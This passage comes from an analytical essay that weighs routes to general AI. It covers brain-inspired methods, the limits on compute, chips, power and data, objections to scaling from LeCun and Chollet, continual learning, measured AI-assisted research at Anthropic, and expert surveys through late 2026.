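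SpikingBrain, which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in 2025, takes the second approach. They started from Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it further. Given a prompt of 4 million tokens, SpikingBrain began to answer more than 100 times as fast as Qwen2.5. But much of that speedup comes from a form of attention that needs less computation and also works without spikes. Since SpikingBrain inherited most of its abilities from Qwen2.5, it is not evidence that spikes make a network more capable.

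The more usual claim is that spikes save energy. A silent unit needs no calculation, and an arriving spike calls for an addition where an ordinary network would multiply and add. If an addition takes about a fifth of the energy, then

energy relative to an ordinary network ≈ 0.2 × share of units firing per step × number of steps.

With 15 percent of units firing over 4 steps, the spiking network uses 12 percent as much energy as a conventional network. Over 32 steps, it uses 96 percent. The formula ignores the energy needed to move data in and out of memory, which is often the larger share. Published savings are therefore suspect when they come from counting operations rather than measuring a working chip. On conventional processors, spiking can be very inefficient: CerebroSim, the 2026 simulation with 86 billion neurons, reached about 1 percent of its machine's peak speed.

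Neuromorphic chips are meant to solve this problem. They place memory next to the circuits that use it and do most of their work only when a signal arrives. In 2025 a team including Intel researchers ran a language model with 370 million parameters on Intel's Loihi 2 chip. In early results, it ran up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The team had also redesigned the model to avoid the multiplications that dominate ordinary networks, so the gains can't all be attributed to the chip. A fuller test would compare the energy the redesigned model uses on both kinds of hardware at equal accuracy.

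Even a large energy saving would only make an algorithm cheaper to run. That supports the claim that a route is affordable, but it would not supply the missing principle or make the algorithm more general.

Predictive coding is a theory of how the brain learns. Each layer of neurons predicts the activity of the layer below, and only the prediction errors travel upwards. Each connection then changes according to the signals at its own two ends. Standard AI training uses backpropagation, which sends error signals back through every layer in turn, and many neuroscientists doubt that the brain could do this.

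Under some conditions predictive coding makes nearly the same changes to a network as backpropagation, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to produce a more capable network. On ordinary chips it usually takes more computation, because the network has to settle over many steps before it learns from each example. It has also worked poorly in deep networks. In 2025 Francesco Innocenti and colleagues trained predictive coding networks of up to 128 layers, a marked improvement, but on simple image classification tasks. The method might be useful on a neuromorphic chip that can only learn from local signals. To support it as a route to general AI, researchers still need to show that it learns something better than backpropagation does, and on harder tasks than these.

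### Convolution, a borrowing that worked

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that respond to edges in one small part of the scene, and other cells that respond to the same kind of edge across a slightly wider area. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima modeled an artificial neural network on this arrangement, and Yann LeCun and others later trained similar networks with backpropagation.

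Convolutional networks slide a small detector across the whole image and use the same weights everywhere. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a detector 5 pixels wide and 5 pixels high needs 25 weights. Connecting every pixel to every unit in a second layer of the same size would take 784 × 784, or about 615,000. As far as anyone knows, the brain cannot copy weights from one place to another, so the engineers borrowed the principle but departed from the biology where it was not useful.

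LeCun tested the idea by ablation in 1989, with 320 handwritten digits for training and 160 for testing. An ordinary network with one hidden layer identified 87 percent of the test digits, while a network with local connections and shared weights in both of its hidden layers identified 98.4 percent. The advantage persisted at a much larger scale. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, whose organisers kept the test answers secret, a convolutional network had an error rate of 15 percent, compared with 26 percent for the best rival method.

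Convolution, a principle borrowed from the brain, loses its advantage when there is enough training data. In 2020 researchers at Google trained a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million pictures, but slightly better when trained on 300 million. With enough data, the less specialised network could learn what convolution had built in. Other principles borrowed from the brain may also be useful where data are scarce but unnecessary where they are plentiful.

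## Scaling deep learning: is the input available and is it enough?

Advocates of scaling expect more data and computation to lead to general intelligence, much as more pictures improved Google's image transformer. This route could fail in two ways. Developers might run short of chips, power, money or data before reaching general AI (the question of continuation), or they might get all the inputs they want and find that the resulting systems still aren't general (the question of sufficiency).

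### Can the inputs keep growing?

The research institute Epoch AI publishes the most widely used estimates. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Effective compute, which also accounts for better algorithms, has grown even faster. But the combined computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

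Leading developers can outpace chip production for a while because they use only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Suppose that they have 20 percent and quadruple their computing power every year, while the world's total triples. After five years their share would be

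20% × (4/3)⁵ ≈ 84%.

They would then have almost no room to grow their compute faster than the world does. In Dwarkesh Patel's August 2026 interview *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, the two companies reach a majority about a year earlier than in this calculation.

Epoch AI calculates that continued quadrupling after that would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. AI investment is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. If it doubled annually from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, about 7 percent of the world economy at its present size. Epoch thinks such growth is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up the economy dramatically by then. Otherwise computing power would keep growing, but more slowly, since even flat spending adds new and better chips every year.

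Chip production has its own limits. An AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with fast memory and the packaging that joins them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck from late 2024 to early 2025. Memory then became scarcer. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all the supply in the second half of 2025, and Epoch expects the shortage to last through 2027. Advanced logic may be the next bottleneck. Those four companies used only about 11 percent of leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could outbid phone makers for more, but they will need a larger share for their next chips.

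Opinions differ more about power. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* predicted that power would be the first limit on training and chip manufacturing the second. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* now describes power as less of a bottleneck than people think. AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. By contrast, *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that data centres in Northern Virginia wait up to seven years for electricity, and argues that chips are a secondary concern.

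Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* attributes data centers' difficulty getting power to the queue for grid connections, not a lack of energy. The median wait for a power plant to connect was less than 20 months in 2005 and later rose to 55. Developers can avoid this queue by building elsewhere or generating their own power, as xAI did in Memphis with rented gas generators. They have no comparable way around a memory shortage, so memory looks like the tightest limit worldwide at the end of 2026, although power is tighter at particular sites.

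Epoch's 2024 report also concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Recent figures allow a rough check. Nvidia's H100, the chip Epoch uses as its unit, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Running at 40 percent of that for 100 days, one chip does

0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 8.6 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP,

so the run would need almost 60 million of them. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that this record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace a single site could do the run by about the end of 2029. But Meta's Hyperion, one of the largest planned sites, is due to reach only 3.7 million by January 2028. If nothing bigger opens first, that is a doubling time of nearly 11 months, which would delay such a site until about 2031. Developers could still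 meet the 2030 date by training across several sites. They will also have to share the chips with paying customers, whose demand is growing much faster than supply according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

Human writing does not grow nearly this fast. Under a common rule for efficient training, developers divide extra compute equally between a larger model and more data, so 100 times as much compute requires 10 times as much data. Fivefold annual growth in compute therefore requires √5, or about 2.2, times as much text each year, and 25 times as much after four years. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, text may already be short for the computing power of 2026, and will probably be very short for that of 2028 to 2030.

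Developers have partly made up for the shortage of data by improving its quality. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a study Patel did with the Princeton student Jerry Han, which compared public training data and network designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did, mainly because researchers had learned to filter text and to generate useful new text. Models can also learn from their own attempts at tasks, which works best where a computer can check the result. Genewein and colleagues think this may overcome the shortage relatively smoothly.

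Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report, found continued growth to 2030 feasible for every major input. The most credible reasons it gave for growth to depart from the trend were a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and AI taking over much of AI research. The newer figures mostly agree, but the fivefold growth in training compute will be hard to keep up once the leading companies hold most of the world's chips.

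### Why falling error does not settle sufficiency

Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) doubted that scaling current methods would be enough. A scaling law cannot show whether they were right. Suppose a model's error is now 2.0 nats per token, the floor that scaling cannot get below is 1.7, and the exponent b in the scaling law is 0.05. If compute grows 10,000-fold, the gap above the floor shrinks by a factor of 10,000⁰·⁰⁵, or about 1.6, from 0.30 to 0.19. The error falls to 1.89, which means the model's uncertainty about the next token drops from the equivalent of 7.4 equally likely options to 6.6. The formula does not indicate whether a model with that error can run a company or learn a trade.

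The average can also hide the abilities that matter. Suppose that one token in 10,000 depends on a real step of reasoning, and that a model learns to make that step, cutting its error on those tokens from 5 nats to 0.1. Its average error falls by

4.9 / 10,000 ≈ 0.0005 nats,

too little for anyone to notice on the curve. A model could fail to learn the step and still follow the scaling law almost perfectly.

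*Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023) presents this dispute as a debate between two invented characters, a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic points out that language models already predict the next word better than people do, so further gains at that task need not bring generality. The believer answers that scores on a wide range of benchmarks have risen too, and that a model has to learn some physics to predict a physics textbook well. The sceptic replies that many benchmark questions test memory, such as who was US president when Bill Clinton was born. Patel gave a 70 percent chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would reach general AI by 2040.

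Neither character could win the argument by citing the curve. An objection is more useful if it names an ability that larger models will still lack, because people can then test them for it.

### LeCun's objection: no world model and no planning

LeCun argues that a system trained to predict text learns too little about how the world works, and cannot plan. On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, he predicted that even a distant successor of GPT-3 would never learn from text that when somebody pushes a table, an object resting on it moves with it, because this is too obvious for anyone to write down. By 2023 chatbots were correctly answering questions about such situations.

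LeCun has also put the planning problem in mathematical form. A language model writes one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ.

If a model never recovered from a mistake, an error rate of one in a thousand per token would give it about a 1 in 22,000 chance of getting a 10,000-token answer right. Long chains of reasoning would then almost always fail, which the computer-checked proofs of 2026 contradict. Current models often correct their own mistakes, and a proof checker lets developers discard the attempts that went wrong.

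Some direct evidence suggests that these networks contain world models. Patel's 2023 essay describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small transformer on transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They could then work out the position of the pieces from the network's internal state. This refutes the claim that predicting sequences can never produce a model of what the sequences describe. It doesn't show that the method would produce a model of a kitchen or a factory, where far more happens and much of it never appears in text.

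So the general form of LeCun's objection has failed, and a narrower one about the physical world remains open. LeCun's alternative, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), has so far produced only small demonstrations. The best known is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), a model that LeCun helped to develop at Meta. It was trained on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Given a picture of the goal, it predicts the results of possible movements and chooses the sequence that should end closest to that picture. Robot arms using the model picked up and moved objects in unfamiliar laboratories, with success rates of 65 to 80 percent. These results support planning with a learned world model on short tasks, but the model's abilities are far narrower than those of current language models. LeCun left Meta at the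 end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop the approach.

### Chollet's objection: skill without efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmark, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at new tasks, rather than as the skill itself. If two chess players start with the same knowledge, and one reaches a given standard after 100 games and the other after 10 million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chollet argues that scaled networks get their skill from enormous amounts of practice, so they should do badly at easy tasks that are unlike anything in their training.

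Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3 percent on that benchmark's grid puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, people could solve every game, and the leading models scored under 1 percent.

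| Test | Early result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1% (leading models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | None | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

ARC Prize verified the November scores, which Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, somewhat better than Astra.

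Scaled networks can do such tasks, so any prediction that they never could was wrong. It is harder to say whether they now learn efficiently. By the end of 2025 the best verified system had reached 54 percent on ARC-AGI-2, yet three months later the leading models could do almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3. If the skill behind the earlier score had been general, more of it should have carried over. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, and ARC-AGI-3 saturated in only eight months. Scores may have risen that quickly because the models had become better learners, or because developers had worked hard on a new and famous test.

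Different surrounding software raised the same model's score by about 30 points, from 70.3 to 100 percent. The higher score can count in an assessment of the complete system, but the lower one should carry more weight in judging whether the network itself can cope with an unfamiliar situation.

The best test of Chollet's prediction is how models score on a new kind of task when it first appears, before anyone has had time to prepare for it. By that standard the objection was sound in March 2026, and nobody will know whether it still is until the next unfamiliar test. Patel now expects rapid progress, but in November he still told a critic that fast mastery of new video games is one of the main things separating people from current AI.

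### Learning on the job

A newly hired video editor is usually slow at first, then learns the employer's taste, the software's quirks and the lessons of past mistakes. A language model can consult notes or earlier messages, but its weights normally stay fixed after release, so doing a job does not make it permanently more skilled. It lacks continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills from experience during use without losing old ones.

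In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) inferred that this gap was serious because the companies were paying a chain of suppliers to build practice environments that taught models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If the models were close to learning as people do, they could pick up such skills at work, and there would be little point in training each one beforehand. The inference isn't conclusive, because it may be cheaper for an employer to train a skill once and copy it to millions of instances. But that argument applies to common software, not to the habits of one particular office.

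This objection has held up best of those considered here. Patel said in late November 2026 that GPT-6 could solve Millennium Prize problems but couldn't be his video editor. The objection would fail if a model could spend several months in an unfamiliar job, improve about as fast as a new employee, and keep what it learned when moved to another project.

### Mathematics and AI research

The strongest evidence that scaling is enough comes from mathematics. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) reports that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. They have also produced hundreds of other results that specialists had wanted, some for decades. Memorization cannot explain the Millennium Prize solution or these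 other results, because nobody had found them before.

But proof is only part of mathematics. Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who sees very little evidence that current systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry." Patel accepts this, but argues that the models solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability and that AI research may not need it much either. A company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or a model better, and it can measure both. Systems that persistently try ideas from many fields might therefore advance AI even if they never develop a new theory.

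Several measurements suggest that AI systems already help to improve AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of it to help from AI.

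The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning. Anthropic's own figures also suggest acceleration. The company estimated that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, the top tenth of coding-agent users among researchers increased their use from about $1,000 to more than $7,000 a day over the summer, though this does not measure how much the agents helped them.

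METR's broader tests show the limits of this help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates METR's "time horizon", which rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person. The best models can now finish tasks that would take a person about a working week, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. The models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

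Cindy Wu raised a related objection to Patel's argument. Before a system can improve its score on a measure of intelligence, somebody has to define a measure it can't cheat, and this may be most of the work. Patel replied that good measures already exist, such as prediction error on unseen text or the time a model takes to master a new game. Prediction error can be measured, but for the reasons given above it is a poor guide to generality. The time to master a new game is a better guide, and current models do badly on it.

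### Long projects and physical work

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow from one week to one working year in about 20 months. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that this describes real work. Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI to compare the length of task that models complete with 80 percent success to the length implied by benchmark scores. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and the gap was widening. The exact ratios are uncertain because the comparison relies on converting one benchmark scale into another and the companies' tasks differ from METR's, but a gap this large is hard to explain by the conversion alone.

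Small error rates can produce a gap like this. If a project has 200 steps that must all go right, a system with a 99 percent chance of getting each step right finishes it 13 percent of the time, and one with a 99.9 percent chance finishes it 82 percent of the time. This is LeCun's formula applied to a project instead of a sentence. The formula's prediction failed for proofs because a computer can check them. Most projects have no such checker, and a bad decision in the first week may go unnoticed for months.

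It is also unclear whether scaling will be enough to produce physical skill. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicted in late November that by the end of 2027 AI would control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed, which implies that it can't yet. How much this matters depends on the definition of general AI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of theirs, so a system could meet it without being able to clear a table.

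### Patel's change of mind and Erdil's longer estimate

Earlier in 2026 Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at essentially everything, was at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that their lack of basic learning abilities limits their usefulness. But he now expects automated research to close these gaps by producing as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

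Erdil thinks this is unlikely to happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more capable than any human expert, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The other guest, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance of such an explosion above 50 percent and expects weaknesses such as the need for so much data to "melt away" once AI does the research.

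Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about what happens if AI researchers multiply while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Each improvement in algorithms would let the same chips do more research, which might lead to the next improvement. Kokotajlo expects this loop to go a long way before it stops. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence that it would continue through many orders of magnitude. METR's study can't settle the question because Anthropic's chip supply grew rapidly throughout. A slowdown in chip growth around 2029 would be a better test, since progress would then have to come mostly from software.

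Both views are compatible with scaling being viable. Erdil's later date mostly reflects doubt about how fast the remaining work will go. But someone who thinks continual learning requires a discovery nobody is close to making should lower the probability that the route works at all.

### Is it still the same route?

In 2020 scaling mostly meant training larger networks to predict more text. Developers have since added training on human preferences, tools such as web search and code execution, and reasoning training, in which a model practises long chains of thought and is rewarded for correct answers. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. That comparison probably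 overstates the difference, because developers have put less effort into models without reasoning training.

One answer is that this is the same route. The networks are still transformers, developers still train them by gradient descent, and reasoning training itself improves with more compute. Most gains in algorithmic efficiency have come from many small changes, as Genewein and colleagues point out, and nobody treats each of those as a new approach. Patel's 2023 bet explicitly included algorithmic progress, and his believer expected developers to make correct proofs more common by rewarding models for the occasional correct one. On this reading, the advocates' predictions were roughly right.

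The other answer is that the original route stalled and a different one replaced it. Critics who said that predicting text would not be enough can cite everything the companies had to add. Patel's sceptic argued that without a method of this kind, the models would run out of data and stop improving. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has described the change as a move from an age of scaling to an age of research, in the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (Patel). Genewein and colleagues list scaling and paradigm shifts as separate pathways, although they allow that both may happen at once. If "scaling" is defined to include any method that works, no result could count against the claim that scaling is enough.

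Critics can move the boundary too. LeCun's claims were about models that learn from text alone, so someone defending those claims could say they never applied to a model with reasoning training and tools. An assessor can prevent both sides from moving the boundary by giving each version of the route a date and a list of requirements. The 2020 version needed larger networks, more text and more chips, and it produced fluent models that reasoned poorly. The 2026 version adds reasoning training, tasks with checkable answers and tools. Its record in mathematics and programming is far better, but continual learning is the least well met of its requirements.

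The trends in chips, spending and training compute remain a reasonable guide if developers can fill that entry by updating the weights of existing networks more often. If filling it takes a learning rule that nobody has found, those trends will be little help in predicting when someone will find it, and the route will have the same kind of gap as brain-inspired AI.

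## Weighing expert opinion and past verdicts

Nobody can yet show whether continual learning needs a new discovery, and the brain-based routes have gaps just as large, so assessors often rely on expert opinion instead. Most surveys of AI researchers cover when general AI will arrive. A few cover routes to it, and their results depend heavily on who answered and how the question was worded.

### Which approaches experts expected to contribute

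For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied. The survey listed 17 options and asked which "might contribute the most" to a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents could choose several. The table shows ten of the options.

| Option | Share who chose it |
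|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Designs that combine several mental functions in one system | 42.0% |
| Methods that neuroscientists discover in the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Very large datasets | 35.5% |
| A method that nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Evolution-like search | 29.0% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

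Emulation was the only option on which the groups differed significantly. None of the 29 respondents from a list of the 100 most-cited AI researchers chose it, compared with 46 percent (about 33) of the 72 who had attended two Oxford conferences on general AI. Those attendees made up about two-thirds of everyone who chose emulation. Müller and Bostrom had hosted the conferences, and Bostrom had co-written the 2008 emulation roadmap, so the audience probably included unusually many people who took emulation seriously.

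The zero is limited evidence against emulation. If 10 percent of the most-cited researchers favoured emulation, a random sample of 29 would contain none of them about 5 percent of the time. Neither group was chosen for its knowledge of brain scanning or neuron models, which a verdict on emulation requires. The question also did not ask whether emulation would work, so a respondent who was certain that it would, but only long after other methods had succeeded, could reasonably have left the box empty.

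Some respondents seem to have answered carelessly. About 30 people said that no method would ever contribute, but only seven said that the chance of such a machine would never reach 50 percent. At least 23 people therefore either contradicted themselves or skipped the later question. Müller and Bostrom gave little weight to the list of methods, which they included partly to make people think about what the machine would require before guessing a date.

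Neural networks, faster hardware and large datasets, the three ingredients of today's scaling route, came fourth, fifth and sixth in the table. Each got fewer votes than cognitive science, even though a neural network had won the ImageNet competition shortly before the survey began. These three have contributed most to the systems now closest to general AI, though nobody knows yet whether the same will be true of general AI itself.

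In an older poll, the organisers of a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College asked when people would understand the brain well enough to simulate human thought. When the question was about the brain's "basic operations", 21 percent of 89 respondents said never, compared with 14 percent of 110 when it was about the brain's architecture. Sarma and colleagues report that such framing effects are common and can change results substantially. Both versions also assume that simulating thought requires understanding the brain, which advocates of emulation deny.

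### What the AAAI survey asked about scaling

The most quoted verdict on scaling comes from a survey that AAAI (2025) published in March with a report by 24 experienced researchers. Of the 475 respondents, 67 percent worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About 20 percent were students. Landymore reports in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions* that 76 percent thought "scaling up" current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to general AI.

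The wording changed as the result spread. Fortune (2025) kept the phrase "scaling up current approaches", but Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* changed it to scaling up large language models. That claim is narrower, since current approaches in early 2025 also included systems that learned from video or by trial and error. The "dead end" in the title is also a much stronger claim, because a researcher who thought language models needed one more ingredient would have answered "unlikely" without thinking that work on them was wasted.

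The 76 percent may also be based on far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which of the survey's themes to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 percent chose reasoning and 31 percent chose embodied AI, which concerns systems with physical bodies. If the share who chose general AI was between those two, about 150 to 260 people answered its questions. The warning about self-selection in the report's chapter on embodied AI applies here too.

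Most respondents had probably not worked at full scale on the route they were judging. AAAI notes that the leading models are too large and expensive for universities to develop. People at the companies that build them have more relevant experience but also more to gain from optimism. Fortune points out that forecasts by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic help justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending. Academics have interests too, since their research would be of little use if only scale mattered. It would help to compare the answers of respondents who had trained large models with everyone else's.

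The terms "current approaches" and "scaling" mean different things at different dates. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* dates training on human feedback to 2022 and long chains of thought to 2024, so a respondent in 2021 would have been judging a method that had neither. When AAAI published its survey, reasoning models had been on sale for about six months, and some respondents may have been thinking mainly of larger networks trained on more text. Those respondents could be right about that method even if its 2026 successor leads to general AI.

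Other answers in the survey show more clearly what respondents thought was missing. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. Francesca Rossi, who led the AAAI study, gave a reason in her interview with Brodsky in *Beyond big models*. She said models could solve Olympiad problems but still failed at simple arithmetic, so they needed explicit rules to check their answers. Rossi works at IBM, which published the interview and is developing a hybrid system that combines models with such rules. The proofs of 2026 weaken her example, but they also give some support to the hybrid approach, because symbolic proof checkers verified many of them.

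In the same survey, 35 percent of the roughly 147 people who answered the questions on embodied AI agreed that artificial evolution was a promising way to achieve it. They were judging only this use of evolutionary methods, not their promise for general AI.

### Surveys and panels since then

No later survey appears to have repeated the AAAI question. The closest is a 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which tracks forecasts by AI experts and by superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions. Its organisers asked what would enable or block general AI by 2040, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) summarises only the forecasts. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI existed. The definition covered only non-physical work and required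 a system to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. This forecast is close to a verdict that some affordable route exists, but it does not identify the route.

In November 2026 a panel of 12 experts convened by Stanford University gave a more specific verdict. According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford AI100 report*, the panel thinks that scaling is running short of new, high-quality data and that computing for the leading models costs too much. It expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. The panel is mostly judging whether data and computing can keep growing, not whether more of them would be enough for general AI. Many people now count giving a model more time to reason as a form of scaling.

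The Stanford panel is not fully independent of the AAAI one. Its chair, Michael Wooldridge, had been on the AAAI panel, and one of its members, Peter Norvig, had contributed to AAAI's chapter on general AI. Treating the two reports as separate confirmations would count some of the same opinions twice.

### Why forecasters expected machine learning before emulation

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people, including specialists in AI, philosophy, forecasting and digital minds, about several routes at once. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. In early 2025, the respondents estimated which kinds of system could have such experience in principle and which kind would have it first.

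| Type of system | Could have experience in principle | Will be the first to have it |
|---|---|---|
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% |
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% |
| Other, such as brain-like or quantum hardware | 85% | 10% |
| None will ever exist | Not applicable | 20% |

These are median answers, so the last column does not add up to exactly 100. If someone eventually creates a digital mind, brain simulation has about a one in five chance of producing the first one.

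Brain simulation came top in one column and far behind in the other because respondents judged whether it was possible in principle separately from how far it had progressed in practice. They noted that machine learning systems already exist and attract most of the investment. Emulation still needs better scanners and more computing power, and some respondents cited its history of disappointing projects, with one naming part of the Human Brain Project. Others thought that emulation would come first only if machine learning stalled, or that AI might speed up work on emulation.

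The survey was about consciousness, so it does not directly show which route respondents expected to produce general AI. A system could have all the abilities of a human without any experience, and an emulated mouse might have experience without being generally intelligent. The respondents' reasons apply to general AI better than their percentages do, because money, scanners and existing products matter for both goals. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who find digital minds likely or important. They recruited through research groups, academic networks and AI policy organisations, not laboratories that map brains.

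### How experts have done on nearer questions

Sarma and colleagues point out that experts cannot have a track record on the arrival of general AI, since it has not happened. They do have one on nearer-term questions. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of the experts gave an 81 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave only 30 percent. Pessimists often argued that language models were fundamentally the wrong kind of system for this. AI solved one of the problems in 2026. That result favours the more optimistic group by 81 to 30, or 2.7 to 1, though a single success does not make 30 percent an unreasonable forecast.

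The expert panel also underestimated how quickly models would learn to complete longer tasks. When its spring 2026 survey began, the best model could complete software tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, with 80 percent success. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

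These results count against experts who doubted that language models could do mathematics or longer programming tasks. They provide little evidence about emulation, for which no comparable forecasts have reached their target dates. Older verdicts on whole approaches can be checked against decades of later work.

### Minsky and Papert on perceptrons

The perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the late 1950s, learned to sort inputs into two classes. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks of this general type cannot do certain simple tasks unless some of their units receive the whole input.

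The best-known example has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the network should answer "yes" if exactly one of them is 1. With weights v and w and threshold t, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Both inputs are 0, answer "no": 0 ≤ t
- Only the first is 1, answer "yes": v > t
- Only the second is 1, answer "yes": w > t
- Both inputs are 1, answer "no": v + w ≤ t

The middle two conditions imply that v + w is greater than 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so v + w is greater than t. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works, however long the network trains.

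An extra layer solves the problem. One hidden unit can detect that at least one input is 1, and another can detect that both are. The output unit can then produce a "yes" when only the first is active. Minsky and Papert knew that more layers could compute more, but nobody then had a good way to train them. They reported an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and called for research to confirm or reject it.

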